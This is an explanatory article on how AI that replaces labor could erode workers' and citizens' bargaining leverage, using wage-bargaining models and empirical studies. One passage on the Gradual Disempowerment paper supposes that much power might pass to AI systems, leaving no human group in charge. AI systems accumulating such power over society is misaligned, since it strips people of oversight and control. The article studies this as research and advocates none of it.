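# How AI that replaces labor could weaken people's bargaining power over employers and governments

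## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Employers and governments have always depended on ordinary people. Firms need them to make, sell and deliver things, and states need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. People can use this dependence to get better treatment, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. In the 2020s, some economists, legal scholars and AI researchers began to argue that AI could end or greatly reduce this dependence by doing the work instead. In their view, institutions treat people well partly because they have to, and if they no longer had to, public services and political rights would suffer as well as wages.

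The need for people's labor is only part of what restrains employers and rulers. Law, habit and decency also restrain them, and one of the main points in dispute is how well these would hold up if that need disappeared.

### Leverage and the words around it

Leverage is the ability to get better terms from someone because withholding cooperation would leave them worse off. A plumber has plenty of it on a holiday weekend, when a householder with a flooded kitchen will pay double. A teenager who offers to wash a car has very little if a nearby automatic car wash charges $8.

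AI can weaken or strengthen people's bargaining power. It substitutes for a person when it does work in their place, as when a shop's chatbot answers questions that a clerk used to answer. It complements a person when it makes their work more valuable, as when drafting software lets a lawyer take on more clients. The same software can do both if it also replaces the lawyer's typist.

The remaining terms come from bargaining theory, and a small bakery can illustrate them. Suppose a baker's work brings the owner $1,000 a week after the cost of flour and ovens. The baker's outside option, the best she can get by leaving for good, is a supermarket job that pays $600 a week. The owner's outside option is to use frozen dough from a supplier, which would bring in $100 a week after costs. Together they make $300 more than the $700 they would make apart. This $300 is the surplus, and bargaining decides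 who gets it. If the baker's wage is $750, $150 of it is rent, which in economics means pay above the worker's outside option. The bakery's owner is also a capital owner, a term for anyone who owns firms, machines, data centers or AI systems, including a retired teacher with a few shares.

The usual names for the two basic ways of using leverage, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a worker quits or a citizen emigrates. Voice means staying and pressing for change through complaints, petitions or votes. The two affect each other. A manager takes a complaint more seriously when losing the person who made it would hurt, so when losing people does less harm, voice can weaken even though nobody's formal right to complain has changed.

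### The chain from job to government

Put together, the argument has five links, and each can fail separately.

1. AI can do the job, well enough and cheaply enough. This fails if the system makes too many mistakes, or if it works but costs more than the person.
2. The employer then needs the worker less. This fails where AI complements the worker, and also where the law or the customers insist on a human being.
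3. Pay and conditions get worse. They need not, if other employers want the same worker or a contract holds the terms in place.
4. Strikes and refusals cost the employer less. Here the effect could even run backwards: a handful of technicians who keep the AI running might be able to stop more work than the hundreds of people it replaced.
5. Governments depend less on their citizens, because machines produce the taxable income and do part of the work of officials and soldiers. Voters may still be able to remove a government that needs nothing else from them.

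These things also don't have to happen in order. A government could automate much of its army while wages were still rising. A union's strike threat could lose its force in a year when its members got a raise. So evidence has to be sorted by the step in the argument it bears on. A high score on a test of AI's abilities is evidence that AI can do a job, but it doesn't show what will happen to wages, let alone elections.

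### Losing income and losing leverage

Suppose a foundation gives a former truck driver $120,000 a year, twice what she used to earn, and can stop the payments whenever it likes. She has no leverage over the foundation, because she does nothing for it that she could stop doing. If next year it attaches a condition, such as moving to another town, she can accept it or lose the money. As a driver she earned half as much, but she could at least have refused to drive.

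Someone whose wages have been replaced by payments would regain leverage if a court would enforce those payments, or if the recipients could vote out whoever sets them. Much of the disagreement about AI and bargaining power is about whether courts and elections can provide this leverage when people's work no longer does. A proposal that replaces lost wages may still leave people without leverage.

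### Four versions of the thesis

Cynthia Estlund, a scholar of labor law, set out the narrowest version of the argument in *Losing Leverage* (2023). An employee's power on the job depends on how much the employee's departure would hurt each side. Since the 1970s, American firms have used outsourcing, offshoring and gig contracts to reduce the harm to themselves, and Estlund treats automation as another way to do this. She quotes the investment banker Steven Berkenfeld on what chief executives now ask about a piece of work: "Can I automate it? If not, can I outsource it?"

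Estlund's most useful point is that a replacement weakens workers even if the employer never uses it. In the bakery example, if a machine comes on the market that would leave the owner $350 a week, the surplus shrinks from $300 to $50 even if the owner decides not to buy it. The baker who was getting $750 can now hold out for $650 at most. Estlund hypothesizes that such options have weakened American workers, but says that a lawyer lacks the tools to test this. People with scarce skills should feel the effect least. The essay also gives a reason why tax-funded payments may not make up for lost bargaining power. Workers with little power put up with dangerous conditions, harassment and unpaid hours even where the law forbids them, and the payments do not make it safer to object.

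In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the idea from the workplace to whole societies. They argue that people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike and choose what to buy. They also have influence because these systems cannot run without human work and thought, and systems that fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse. The researchers think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen it missing. They point out that pay for work has taken about 60% of US national income for over a century, and that consumers, who mostly spend what they earn, account for around 70% of spending in the economy. If AI did the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and they would have less influence as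 both buyers and producers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would let this happen because competition would force them to. Firms that insist on human decisions would lose to firms that don't, and the winners could spend their profits on shaping law and public opinion, making the state less able to fix the economy's problems. The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay well off through shares or public payments but lose their influence over what the economy does. Nearly everyone would then be in the truck driver's position. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose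 power step by step. If the loss of human cooperation slowed that progress, the process might stall partway.

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organizations have two incentives to look after people: people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. They give the example of a Silicon Valley company that does its engineers' laundry. Clean shirts do not raise revenue, but an engineer whom rivals would gladly hire can ask for them. Once the company no longer needs the engineer, it drops the service, and they argue that a state that no longer needs educated taxpayers has the same reason to stop paying for schools. They draw this pattern from states that live on oil revenue. They acknowledge that incentives alone do not predict what will happen, since cultures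 and institutions are slow to change. They also concede that abundance from AI may cushion people, but they do not think it makes the loss of power unimportant, because people cannot rely in the long run on an arrangement that gives them no power.

Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, gives the bleakest version of the argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He calls it a tail risk, meaning an outcome that may well be unlikely but would be catastrophic. Social classes have so far needed each other. Even a feudal lord, who specialized in violence, relied on other people to grow his food and was bound to them by obligations. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays wages, and buys food and services with the profit, and the state taxes several of these transactions. With capable enough robots, the family could use the factory to make robots that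 farm its land and clean its house. It would then pay no wages and sell nothing, leaving the state almost nothing to tax. An elite living like this would have no material reason to support public education or a universal basic income (a regular payment to every person). Carvalho adds that it would also meet fewer people outside its own circle, so the sympathy that might have replaced self-interest as a reason for support would fade too.

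These accounts assume very different levels of technology. Estlund's requires only a machine good enough to threaten one group of workers, and it could be true now. The others require AI, and eventually robots, that can do nearly everything. Nobody can yet observe such an economy, so these accounts rely on reasoning and historical comparison. They also disagree about who would gain. Drago and Laine expect a few laboratories, states and suppliers to gain. Carvalho also expects a small elite to gain, but thinks the dependence between classes could end even if AI were cheap and many firms sold it. Kulveit and colleagues allow that much of the power might pass to AI systems, leaving no human group in charge.

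### How much paid work AI can do now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measure of whether AI can take over a whole piece of paid work. It collects 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project (mean 28.9), and the median cost was $200 (mean about $633). An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

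In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate reached 15.8% within eight months, with a model called Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced a successor on November 9, 2026, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists its score as 41.3%, more than sixteen times the top score thirteen months earlier. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

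Price matters as well as quality. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5. If every attempt had used up the cap, each accepted project would have cost about $950 including failures, more than the average professional charged. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same cap, the figure would be about $363. The comparison is rough, since the projects that AI gets right may be the cheaper ones, and it leaves out the cost of checking. Checking has been an obstacle. The Center's automated judge passed 17.9% of the work of one model, GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A client who hands a project to AI may therefore still need a person who can tell good work from bad. The Center also found that AI's success rate did not fall as the hours a human needed went up, so taking on longer projects would not protect workers from AI competition.

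The 41.3% figure comes from a limited set of freelance projects, so it should not be read as a share of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work in teams and anything that requires talking to the client, and the projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, because somebody has already written down what the client wants and gathered the files. Most employees do much of that gathering themselves. The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's recurring tasks, including graphic design and planning research, and applied the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report an average score of 65% for the leading models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in a further round, including Fable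 5.2, met the standard for an employee.

Cost is the main obstacle to replacing physical labor. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, but that they are cost-competitive with human labor for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

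## Wage bargaining when the employer can use AI instead

In the bakery example, a machine that the owner never bought cut the surplus from $300 to $50. How much of such a loss comes out of the worker's pay depends on how the two sides bargain. Economists have two standard accounts of this bargaining. In one, even mediocre AI lowers the wage, while in the other, AI doesn't affect the wage until the employer would earn more by using it than by employing the worker at her current pay.

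### The Nash wage

The first account goes back to the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) and uses three amounts. The job brings in y when a person does it. The worker's fallback is b, which in the bakery example was the supermarket job. The employer's fallback is f, the profit from having AI do the job after paying the AI supplier and anyone who checks the output.

If the two agree on a wage w, the worker is better off by w − b and the employer by y − w − f. These gains add up to y − b − f, which is the surplus. The wage cancels out because it only moves money from one side to the other. Suppose the worker gets a share β of the surplus, which economists call her bargaining weight. Then w − b = β(y − b − f), and so

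w = b + β(y − b − f)

Nash listed properties that a reasonable agreement should have, for example that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. He then proved that only one agreement has all of them, the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. With unequal weights, the product becomes (w − b)^β × (y − w − f)^(1 − β). Taking its logarithm and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives β/(w − b) = (1 − β)/(y − w − f), which rearranges into the formula above.

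Suppose a job brings in $100 an hour, the worker could get $40 elsewhere, and she and the employer split the surplus evenly (β = 1/2). If AI is useless for this job (f = 0), the surplus is $60 and the wage is $70. If AI could earn the employer $30 an hour (f = 30), the surplus falls to $30 and the wage to $55. At f = 55, the surplus is only $5 and the wage is $42.50. At f = 60, there is no surplus, so the worker gets the $40 she could get elsewhere, and the employer earns $60 an hour whether it keeps her or uses AI.

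As in the bakery, the wage can fall without anyone being replaced. At f = 30, the employer makes $45 an hour with the worker and would make only $30 with AI, so the employer doesn't use AI. The worker's wage still falls by $15 an hour. Employment figures and surveys of how many firms use AI would show no change.

Each extra dollar of f lowers the wage by β dollars, so the workers with the most bargaining power lose the most. A rise in f from 0 to 30 cuts the wage from $85 to $62.50 when β = 3/4, and from $55 to $47.50 when β = 1/4. A worker whose wage already equaled her $40 fallback loses nothing.

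AI that also makes the worker more productive can undo the damage, because the wage depends on the difference between y and f. If the system that could earn $30 by itself also raises what the worker brings in from $100 to $130, the wage is back at $70. (AI may change b as well, if other employers can also use it.)

### When using AI means ending the talks

The formula treats b and f as what the two sides get if they fail to agree, but when an employer turns down a request for $70, the two sides usually keep talking. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models wage talks and similar negotiations as a series of offers and counteroffers, and shows that the amounts that belong in the formula depend on why the two sides want to settle. If both fear that the talks could collapse for good at any moment, b and f are the right amounts. If they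 only dislike waiting, the formula should use their disagreement payoffs, meaning what each side receives while the talks are stalled. Whatever a side can get only by walking out then matters only if it is more than that side would get by staying, a rule economists call the outside-option principle.

Suppose neither side earns anything while the talks last, and both are equally impatient. They split the $100 evenly, so the wage is $50. The worker could earn $40 elsewhere, but that doesn't raise her wage, because she would be worse off leaving. Now suppose the employer could get $30 an hour by ending the talks and using AI. Threatening to do so doesn't lower the wage, because he would get $30 instead of $50. If AI would give him $55, the threat becomes credible. He must then get at least $55 from hiring her, which leaves her with $45. If AI would give him $60, she gets $40.

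The table compares these wages with the Nash wages. Its last column shows a case discussed below, in which AI does the work during the talks and the worker earns nothing.

| Employer's profit from AI (f) | Nash wage | Wage if using AI means ending the talks | Wage if AI works during the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| 55 | 42.50 | 45 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

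The two accounts differ because the Nash wage depends fully on each side's fallback, even one that side would never take, while under the outside-option principle a fallback only sets a minimum on what that side gets. As AI improves, the Nash wage falls by 50 cents for each dollar that f rises. The outside-option wage stays the same until f passes $50, then falls dollar for dollar. A worker paid the outside-option wage could watch AI improve for years with no effect on her pay, then quickly lose everything above her fallback.

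Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the outside-option principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money that shrank with each delay, and one of the two could leave and take a fixed payment. A small payment made little difference to the split. When the payment was worth more than half the money, the person who could take it tended to get about that amount. This fits the principle better than it fits an even split of the surplus. But the experimenter decided what happened while the players disagreed, whereas at work this depends on the job and the technology.

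*The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain* (Hall and Milgrom, 2008) applied the same reasoning to hiring. Once an employer has found a suitable candidate, both would lose by starting the search again, so neither can credibly threaten to leave over a few dollars, but either can hold out. The wage then depends mostly on what delay costs each side, such as lost output for the employer and lost pay, less any unemployment benefit, for the candidate. The model includes a small chance that talks collapse, so outside options still affect the wage, but much less than they affect the Nash wage. Hall and Milgrom wanted to explain why wages change so little when unemployment rises or falls. On their account, an important question about AI is whether it can do the work while the two sides are still talking.

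An industrial robot that takes months to order and install can't replace the worker during a wage dispute, so it is an outside option and the third column of the table applies. AI that the employer can switch on this afternoon, and off again after a deal, reduces his losses from delay, so it can lower the wage even if he would never want to rely on it permanently. If the worker can also earn $40 an hour in temporary work while she holds out, the result is exactly the Nash wage. If she earns nothing while she holds out, she does even worse. When the AI earns him $30 an hour (f = 30), the two sides would split the remaining $70 equally and she would get $35. But she can get $40 by leaving, so the employer has to pay her $40. AI that earns him only $20 an hour would be enough to push her wage down to $40.

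Freelance work probably comes closest to this case. A client haggling with a designer could give the same brief and files to an AI agent that day. An employee's work is harder to hand over, and an employee who asks for a raise usually keeps working at her old pay while she waits for an answer. AI does little to weaken her position until she threatens to stop work or leave.

### Why the threat grows in good times

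Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, modeled how the threat of automation affects the whole American labor market. In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), they argue that the threat holds down wages and makes unemployment swing more widely.

Leduc and Liu start from the standard search model of hiring. Job seekers and firms with vacancies need time to find each other, so when a firm and a candidate meet, both gain by avoiding another search, and they bargain over that gain. In the usual version, firms keep opening vacancies until one more would be worth nothing, so an employer whose talks with a candidate fail is left with a worthless vacancy. *Robots or Workers?* (2020), an earlier draft, makes vacancies costly to create, so firms open fewer of them and an unfilled one keeps some value.

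Part of that value comes from the chance to automate. At the start of each quarter, a firm with an unfilled vacancy learns what automating it would cost that quarter, an amount the model draws at random. If the cost is less than the value of having a robot do the job minus the value of keeping the vacancy open, the firm buys the robot and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise, it looks for a worker. When it finds one, the two split the surplus as in the Nash wage, with equal weights. If they don't agree, the firm still has a vacancy, which it may fill with somebody else or automate in a later quarter, so the value of a vacancy serves as f. A better chance of automating raises that value and lowers the wage, even in jobs that people go on doing.

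In the usual search model, a boom raises pay because vacancies are hard to fill and job seekers find work quickly. In Leduc and Liu's model, a boom also makes robots more valuable to firms, so firms automate a larger share of their unfilled vacancies, and each vacancy gains value. This gives employers a better fallback in wage bargaining when workers would otherwise be in a stronger position. It also encourages hiring, because firms have more reason to create a vacancy they might later automate. The result can be low unemployment with slow wage growth, as in the United States in the late 2010s.

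In their 2020 draft, Leduc and Liu fit the model to quarterly American data from 1985 to 2018 on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity. The number of vacancies per unemployed person is about 40 times as volatile as the real wage in those data, which search models have long had trouble explaining. Without automation, the model gives a ratio of about 9. To test whether a loss of bargaining weight alone would have the same effect as the threat of automation, Leduc and Liu remove the automation choice, halve the workers' weight, and simulate a boom that begins when people start to value the future more. Wages still rise in this version, whereas they fall slightly when the threat of automation is present. Weaker unions and a stronger threat of automation would therefore affect wage figures differently, though both are bad for workers.

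The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Removing automation reduces the volatility ratio by more than 75% in the 2020 draft, but by 36% in the February 2023 version of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, according to a progress.org summary. The model changed between the two versions. In the draft, robots' output is a perfect substitute for workers' output, while the *Online Appendix* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) allows for imperfect substitution. The appendix also includes a version with two kinds of workers, in which robots compete with less skilled workers but need skilled workers alongside them. In that version, adding robots raises skilled workers' pay.

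Leduc and Liu also used an early version of the model to explain the fall in the labor share, the part of national income paid for work. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), they concluded that automation had contributed substantially. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Robots Are Hurting U.S. Workers' Wages, Regional Fed Study Finds*, the share fell from 63% in 2000 to about 56%, but in the model it would have stayed at around 59.5% without automation. Automation therefore accounts for about half of the fall in the model, through both the jobs robots took and the threat of automation. The estimate calls for caution because the 2020 draft notes that the model deals with the labor share's ups and downs over the business cycle, not its long-run trend.

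A bigger weakness is how the model treats bargaining. Leduc and Liu take their bargaining weight and unemployment benefit from Hall and Milgrom, but not their account of how people bargain. The firm is left with a vacancy only if it sends the candidate away. Under the outside-option principle, the vacancy's value would hardly affect the wage unless the firm would prefer the vacancy to the hire. Much of the threat's effect on wages in this model therefore depends on using the Nash wage.

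The 2023 version also tests the model on 15 American industries between 2001 and 2019. When computers got cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in industries with more automatable work. The model predicts this result, but the result concerns hiring and doesn't show that anyone accepted lower pay. Henrique Basso and Omar Rachedi, whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *Real Work*, also provide indirect evidence. They compare American metropolitan areas and find that automation makes inflation less sensitive to unemployment. In their model, this happens because the option to automate stops wages from responding to a tight labor market.

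### Pay in threatened occupations

A direct test needs data on the pay of people whose employers could automate their jobs but haven't. Arnoud (2019), in the unpublished paper *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, comes close. It combines the Current Population Survey, the American government's monthly household survey, with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 index, which estimates the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Arnoud finds that wages are lower in occupations where the threat is greater, and that an extra year of experience adds less to pay there. Leduc and Liu report that, in an earlier version, Arnoud also found slower wage growth in the more exposed occupations after controlling for workers' observable characteristics.

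The index is a forecast about technology and doesn't include what a particular employer would earn by automating, so it measures f only loosely. Workers in threatened occupations might also lose pay for other reasons, such as offshoring. Comparing firms that differ in their ability to automate would give a cleaner test. Equitable Growth's *Automation threat and wage bargaining* describes a $15,000 grant that Arnoud received in 2018 to study British records that link workers to their employers. The findings reported in 2019 come from the American survey.

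*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) used the same index and survey and got the opposite result. It followed 301 occupations from 2005 to 2019. Weekly earnings grew about 0.37% a year faster in an occupation certain to disappear, according to the index, than in one with no risk, a difference of 5.3% over the period. Employment grew 3.5% a year more slowly. The researchers then compared only occupations that had gained workers between 2005 and 2013, to leave out jobs that computers were already taking, and the gap in earnings growth shrank to 0.21% a year. A simpler explanation may be that the index tends to give low-paid jobs a higher risk, and American pay grew fastest at the bottom in the late 2010s, as unemployment fell and many states raised their minimum wages.

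Cavounidis and colleagues theorize that the threat of obsolescence could raise a trade's pay through recruitment instead of bargaining. If young people expect a trade to collapse at some unknown date, fewer of them learn it, because they might be stuck with a useless skill. Employers who still need the work done have to compete for fewer people, so the wage goes up. The researchers call the extra pay an obsolescence rent. It attracts older workers, who may retire before the collapse, so the workforce ages as it shrinks.

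In this model the higher wage compensates new recruits for a risk and doesn't make them better off than earlier ones. Fewer young people choose the trade than before the threat appeared, and that can only be because its expected earnings over a working life have fallen.

Their historical case is the American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. The United States had about 10,000 registered trucks in 1910 and just over a million in 1920. The researchers place the period of dread between those years, when people could see that trucks were coming but didn't know how soon. From census records, they count 421,983 teamsters in 1910, 350,657 in 1920 and 177,815 in 1930. During the 1910s, men who were 30 by the end of the decade joined the trade at about 66% of the rate for 30-year-olds in the decade before, while the oldest men became more likely to join.

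The wage comparison uses union pay scales for drivers of two-horse teams in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco, and for trades that had paid about the same in the late 1890s, such as carpentry and house painting. In 1919 the teamsters' wage relative to those trades was 8.1% higher than in 1913–16. A year later it had dropped by 19.8%.

The rise is only marginally significant, and it happened during the First World War, which could have increased demand for hauling. Cavounidis and colleagues answer that railroad freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. The pay scales also cover the whole trade, so they show that teamsters in general earned more for a while, but not what new drivers earned. The finding that entrants received extra pay for joining a doomed trade comes from the model, with support from the ages of the men who joined.

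The teamsters' case may be consistent with the Nash wage, because for much of this period trucks were more a future threat than a present alternative. A 1913 *Scientific American* article cited in the study found that horses hauling half-ton or two-ton loads went further per dollar than gasoline trucks of the same size, though not as far as electric ones. Roads were also poor. Employers therefore had no clearly better way to move goods, so f was low, while young men could already see that the trade was likely to decline. After the war, army surplus trucks flooded the civilian market, and the teamsters' relative wage collapsed. The prospect of a machine can therefore raise pay before employers can use it, and the machine can lower pay once they can. Since robots still cost too much for most physical work, many manual trades may be closer to the teamsters' position in 1913 than in 1920.

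### Robots and employer power in Germany

Employers have been able to buy industrial robots for decades, so robots can be used to study a threat to replace workers that employers could carry out. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) examines German manufacturing from 1997 to 2018. It measures the markdown, the gap between what a worker adds to revenue and her wage, as a percentage of the wage. The markdown was 27% at the average plant, so a worker there received 79 cents of each extra euro she brought in. At the median plant it was 13%.

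Byambasuren then tests whether the markdown rose in districts with more exposure to robots. Exposure is measured by assigning the national growth in car-industry robots to districts according to how many of their workers are in that industry. German firms may buy robots when demand is strong or workers are scarce, and both would affect pay directly. To avoid confusing these effects with the effect of robots, the study uses only the part of the growth that is predicted by robot purchases in Spain, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

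For German manufacturing workers as a whole, robots had practically no effect on the wage markdown. The effect appears only among workers with routine tasks in East German districts where union coverage is below the national median. For them, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by about 5 percentage points. A routine worker with the average German markdown would then get about 75 cents of each extra euro they generate, instead of 77. In districts with higher union coverage, the estimates were about a tenth as large and statistically insignificant.

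A threat would plausibly do the most damage there, because East Germany has fewer and smaller employers and its workers are reluctant to move west, which leaves them with poor alternatives. Collective agreements covered 35% of eastern workers in 2018, compared with 48% in the west. Most of the large car makers are in West Germany, so eastern firms may have had the option of using robots more often than they actually used them. Across German manufacturing as a whole, only about 7% of plants used robots in 2018.

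But the evidence for this effect is fragile. Byambasuren found it only after dividing workers by region, union coverage and type of task, and testing a dozen groups gives a fair chance of finding one significant result by luck. The group that showed the effect has only 527 observations, each covering one district in one year, and foreign robot purchases predict German ones less well there than in the full sample. The effect held up in some checks, but when Byambasuren added robots from other industries, it was no longer statistically significant under the stricter method of calculating errors. Wages in these districts did not clearly fall either. A markdown can rise because workers produce more for the same pay, and robots that a firm has already installed could cause that without any threat to replace workers.

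The German and American studies also differ on unions. Arnoud finds that the threat of automation lowers wages more where unions are stronger, and Byambasuren finds an effect only where they are weak. Both results are consistent with the Nash wage. When a union wins its members a larger share of the surplus, each dollar of f lowers their wage by more, as in Arnoud's result. But a union can also reduce f by making it slow or expensive to replace people, and German workers can do this through works councils and seats on company boards. If this explains the difference, unions protect workers from the threat of automation when they have a say in how the employer uses machines, but winning high wages without such a say leaves their members more exposed.

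## What happens to workers' other choices

The examples so far kept the worker's outside option at $40 an hour regardless of what AI could do, which makes sense if only one employer has the AI. But software that can keep one firm's books can keep the books of every firm in town, and then the other jobs a bookkeeper could take get worse as well.

### When every employer has the same fallback

Someone who quits usually hopes to find similar work. Her outside option is therefore roughly an average of two incomes: the wage at other employers, and what she would live on if none of them hired her, such as unemployment benefits. If p is her chance of getting another job and z is her income without one, then

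b = p × (wage elsewhere) + (1 − p) × z

Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2022), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, use nearly the same formula to study American wages.

Suppose a job brings in $100 an hour, the worker and the employer split the surplus evenly, p is 0.8 and z is $30. All employers are alike, so they all pay the same wage, w. Without AI, the Nash formula gives w = (100 + b)/2, where b, the worker's outside option, equals 0.8w + 6. Solving these equations gives a wage of $88.33 and an outside option of $76.67.

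If one employer gains an AI fallback worth $10 an hour, the wage it pays falls by half of that, or $5, but its workers can still look for jobs elsewhere that pay $88.33. If all employers gain the fallback, the jobs elsewhere pay $5 less too. That lowers b, the value of workers' other choices, by $4, which lets every employer cut pay by another $2. The new cut lowers b by $1.60 and the wage by a further 80 cents, and the cuts keep shrinking from there. They add up to $5/(1 − 0.4), or $8.33, so the wage ends up at $80 even though nobody has lost a job.

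An AI fallback of f lowers the wage by βf if one employer has it and by βf/(1 − (1 − β)p) if all do. The difference is largest for workers who could change jobs easily. With β = 1/2, the loss when all employers have AI is 11% larger than when only one does if p = 0.2, and 67% larger if p = 0.8. The difference is also larger when workers have a low bargaining weight, because their pay depends mostly on what other employers would offer. With β = 1/4 and p = 0.8, a cut of $2.50 when one employer has AI becomes $6.25 when all of them do.

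AI can also reduce p, a worker's chance of finding another job, by filling openings that would have gone to people. If p drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the wage falls to $80 even if no employer could replace its current staff.

| Case | Outside option (b) | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76.67 | 88.33 |
| One employer has a fallback worth 10 | 76.67 | 83.33 |
| All employers have it | 70.00 | 80.00 |
| No fallback, but p falls to 0.6 | 60.00 | 80.00 |
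| All have it and p falls to 0.6 | 55.71 | 72.86 |

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates how p might fall when AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people at 25 firms. People find openings slowly and by chance, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms in every period. AI raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when it cost 70% as much as a person, and by 9.2 points when it cost the same. Cheaper AI led firms to expand, which created openings for people too, while firms with more expensive AI stayed small. At equal cost, firms dismissed nobody, and the whole rise in unemployment came from AI filling openings. The numbers don't describe a real market, and the model can't show effects on pay because its wages are fixed. It does show that people's chances of finding another job can shrink even when firms lay nobody off.

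The feedback example assumes that pay at one employer affects pay at others. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. Neighboring hospitals responded when American veterans' hospitals raised nurses' pay, but other employers in the same places did not respond when large low-wage companies set their own pay floors. These studies cover changes at one or a few employers, whereas AI could reach a whole industry at once. Agreements that raise pay across an industry are a closer comparison, and many studies find that they affect pay elsewhere.

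### How much alternatives move pay

Austria raised unemployment benefits in four reforms between 1976 and 2001, each time only for people in certain earnings ranges. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2018) used these reforms to measure how much the value of being out of work affects wages. They compared the pay of employed people whose potential benefits had risen with that of similar people whose benefits had not. Austria suits this test because even people who quit can claim benefits, after a 28-day wait.

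In the example above, an extra dollar of z would raise the wage by 17 cents. The researchers' Nash model, fitted to Austrian conditions, predicts 24 to 48 cents. The actual rise was less than one cent, and the data rule out a rise of more than three. Wages rose no more for low-paid workers or for those who could expect long unemployment.

Better jobs elsewhere raise pay. This is hard to measure because whatever improves a person's alternatives, such as a boom in her trade, usually also makes her more valuable to her present employer. Caldwell and Harmon (2019), in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, addressed this problem by relying on the fact that people hear about openings from former coworkers. They used Danish records from 2008 to 2016 to identify people whose former coworkers were at firms that had started hiring. Ten extra positions at those firms made a person 15% more likely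 to change jobs that month and raised her earnings by about $50 over the year.

The average is small because most people's pay didn't change. If the whole gain went to those who renegotiated, their base pay rose by about 11%. People who stayed with their employer gained about a fifth as much as those who moved, so some employers pay more to keep workers who could leave. Professionals gained almost five times as much as the least skilled workers.

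In the 2024 version of their paper, Schubert and colleagues used 16 million American resumes to find out which occupations people move to from each job. When pay in those other occupations rose by 1%, pay in the worker's own occupation rose by 0.1% within the year. Having fewer employers also lowered pay, especially for people who could not easily change occupation. Where a few employers did most of the local hiring, pay was about 10% lower than in a typical local labor market for occupations that people rarely leave, such as nursing and security work, and about 3% lower for bank tellers and counter attendants, who change occupation more often. If AI affects only one occupation, workers who can move to another have some protection, but they lose it if AI also affects the occupations they could move to.

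The outside-option principle helps reconcile the Austrian result with the other two. An employee who threatens to quit and live on unemployment benefits is probably bluffing, even if benefits are somewhat higher, but one with an offer from another firm may well take it. The principle doesn't explain why pay also didn't respond to benefits among people just hired from unemployment, who had no other job to fall back on. Some employers may set a wage for the position and not bargain at all.

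The loss of other jobs to AI should therefore worry workers more than a cut in benefits. The evidence also suggests that the feedback example is too pessimistic in assuming that a dollar of extra pay elsewhere directly raises the wage by 40 cents. If the true figure were 10 cents, in line with the American estimate, a $5 cut at every employer would grow to only about $5.60. But that estimate covers only other occupations, and other employers in the same line of work probably matter more. The Austrian reforms also took place in an economy where most people who lost a job could expect to find another. If AI made p very small, the outside option would consist almost entirely of z, and no study has observed wages under those conditions.

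Caldwell and Harmon's model, fit to their results, gives a rough estimate that wage growth slows significantly when employed people hear about jobs half as often. Skilled workers lose mainly because they have less to bargain with at their current firm, and less skilled workers mainly because they move to better-paying firms less often.

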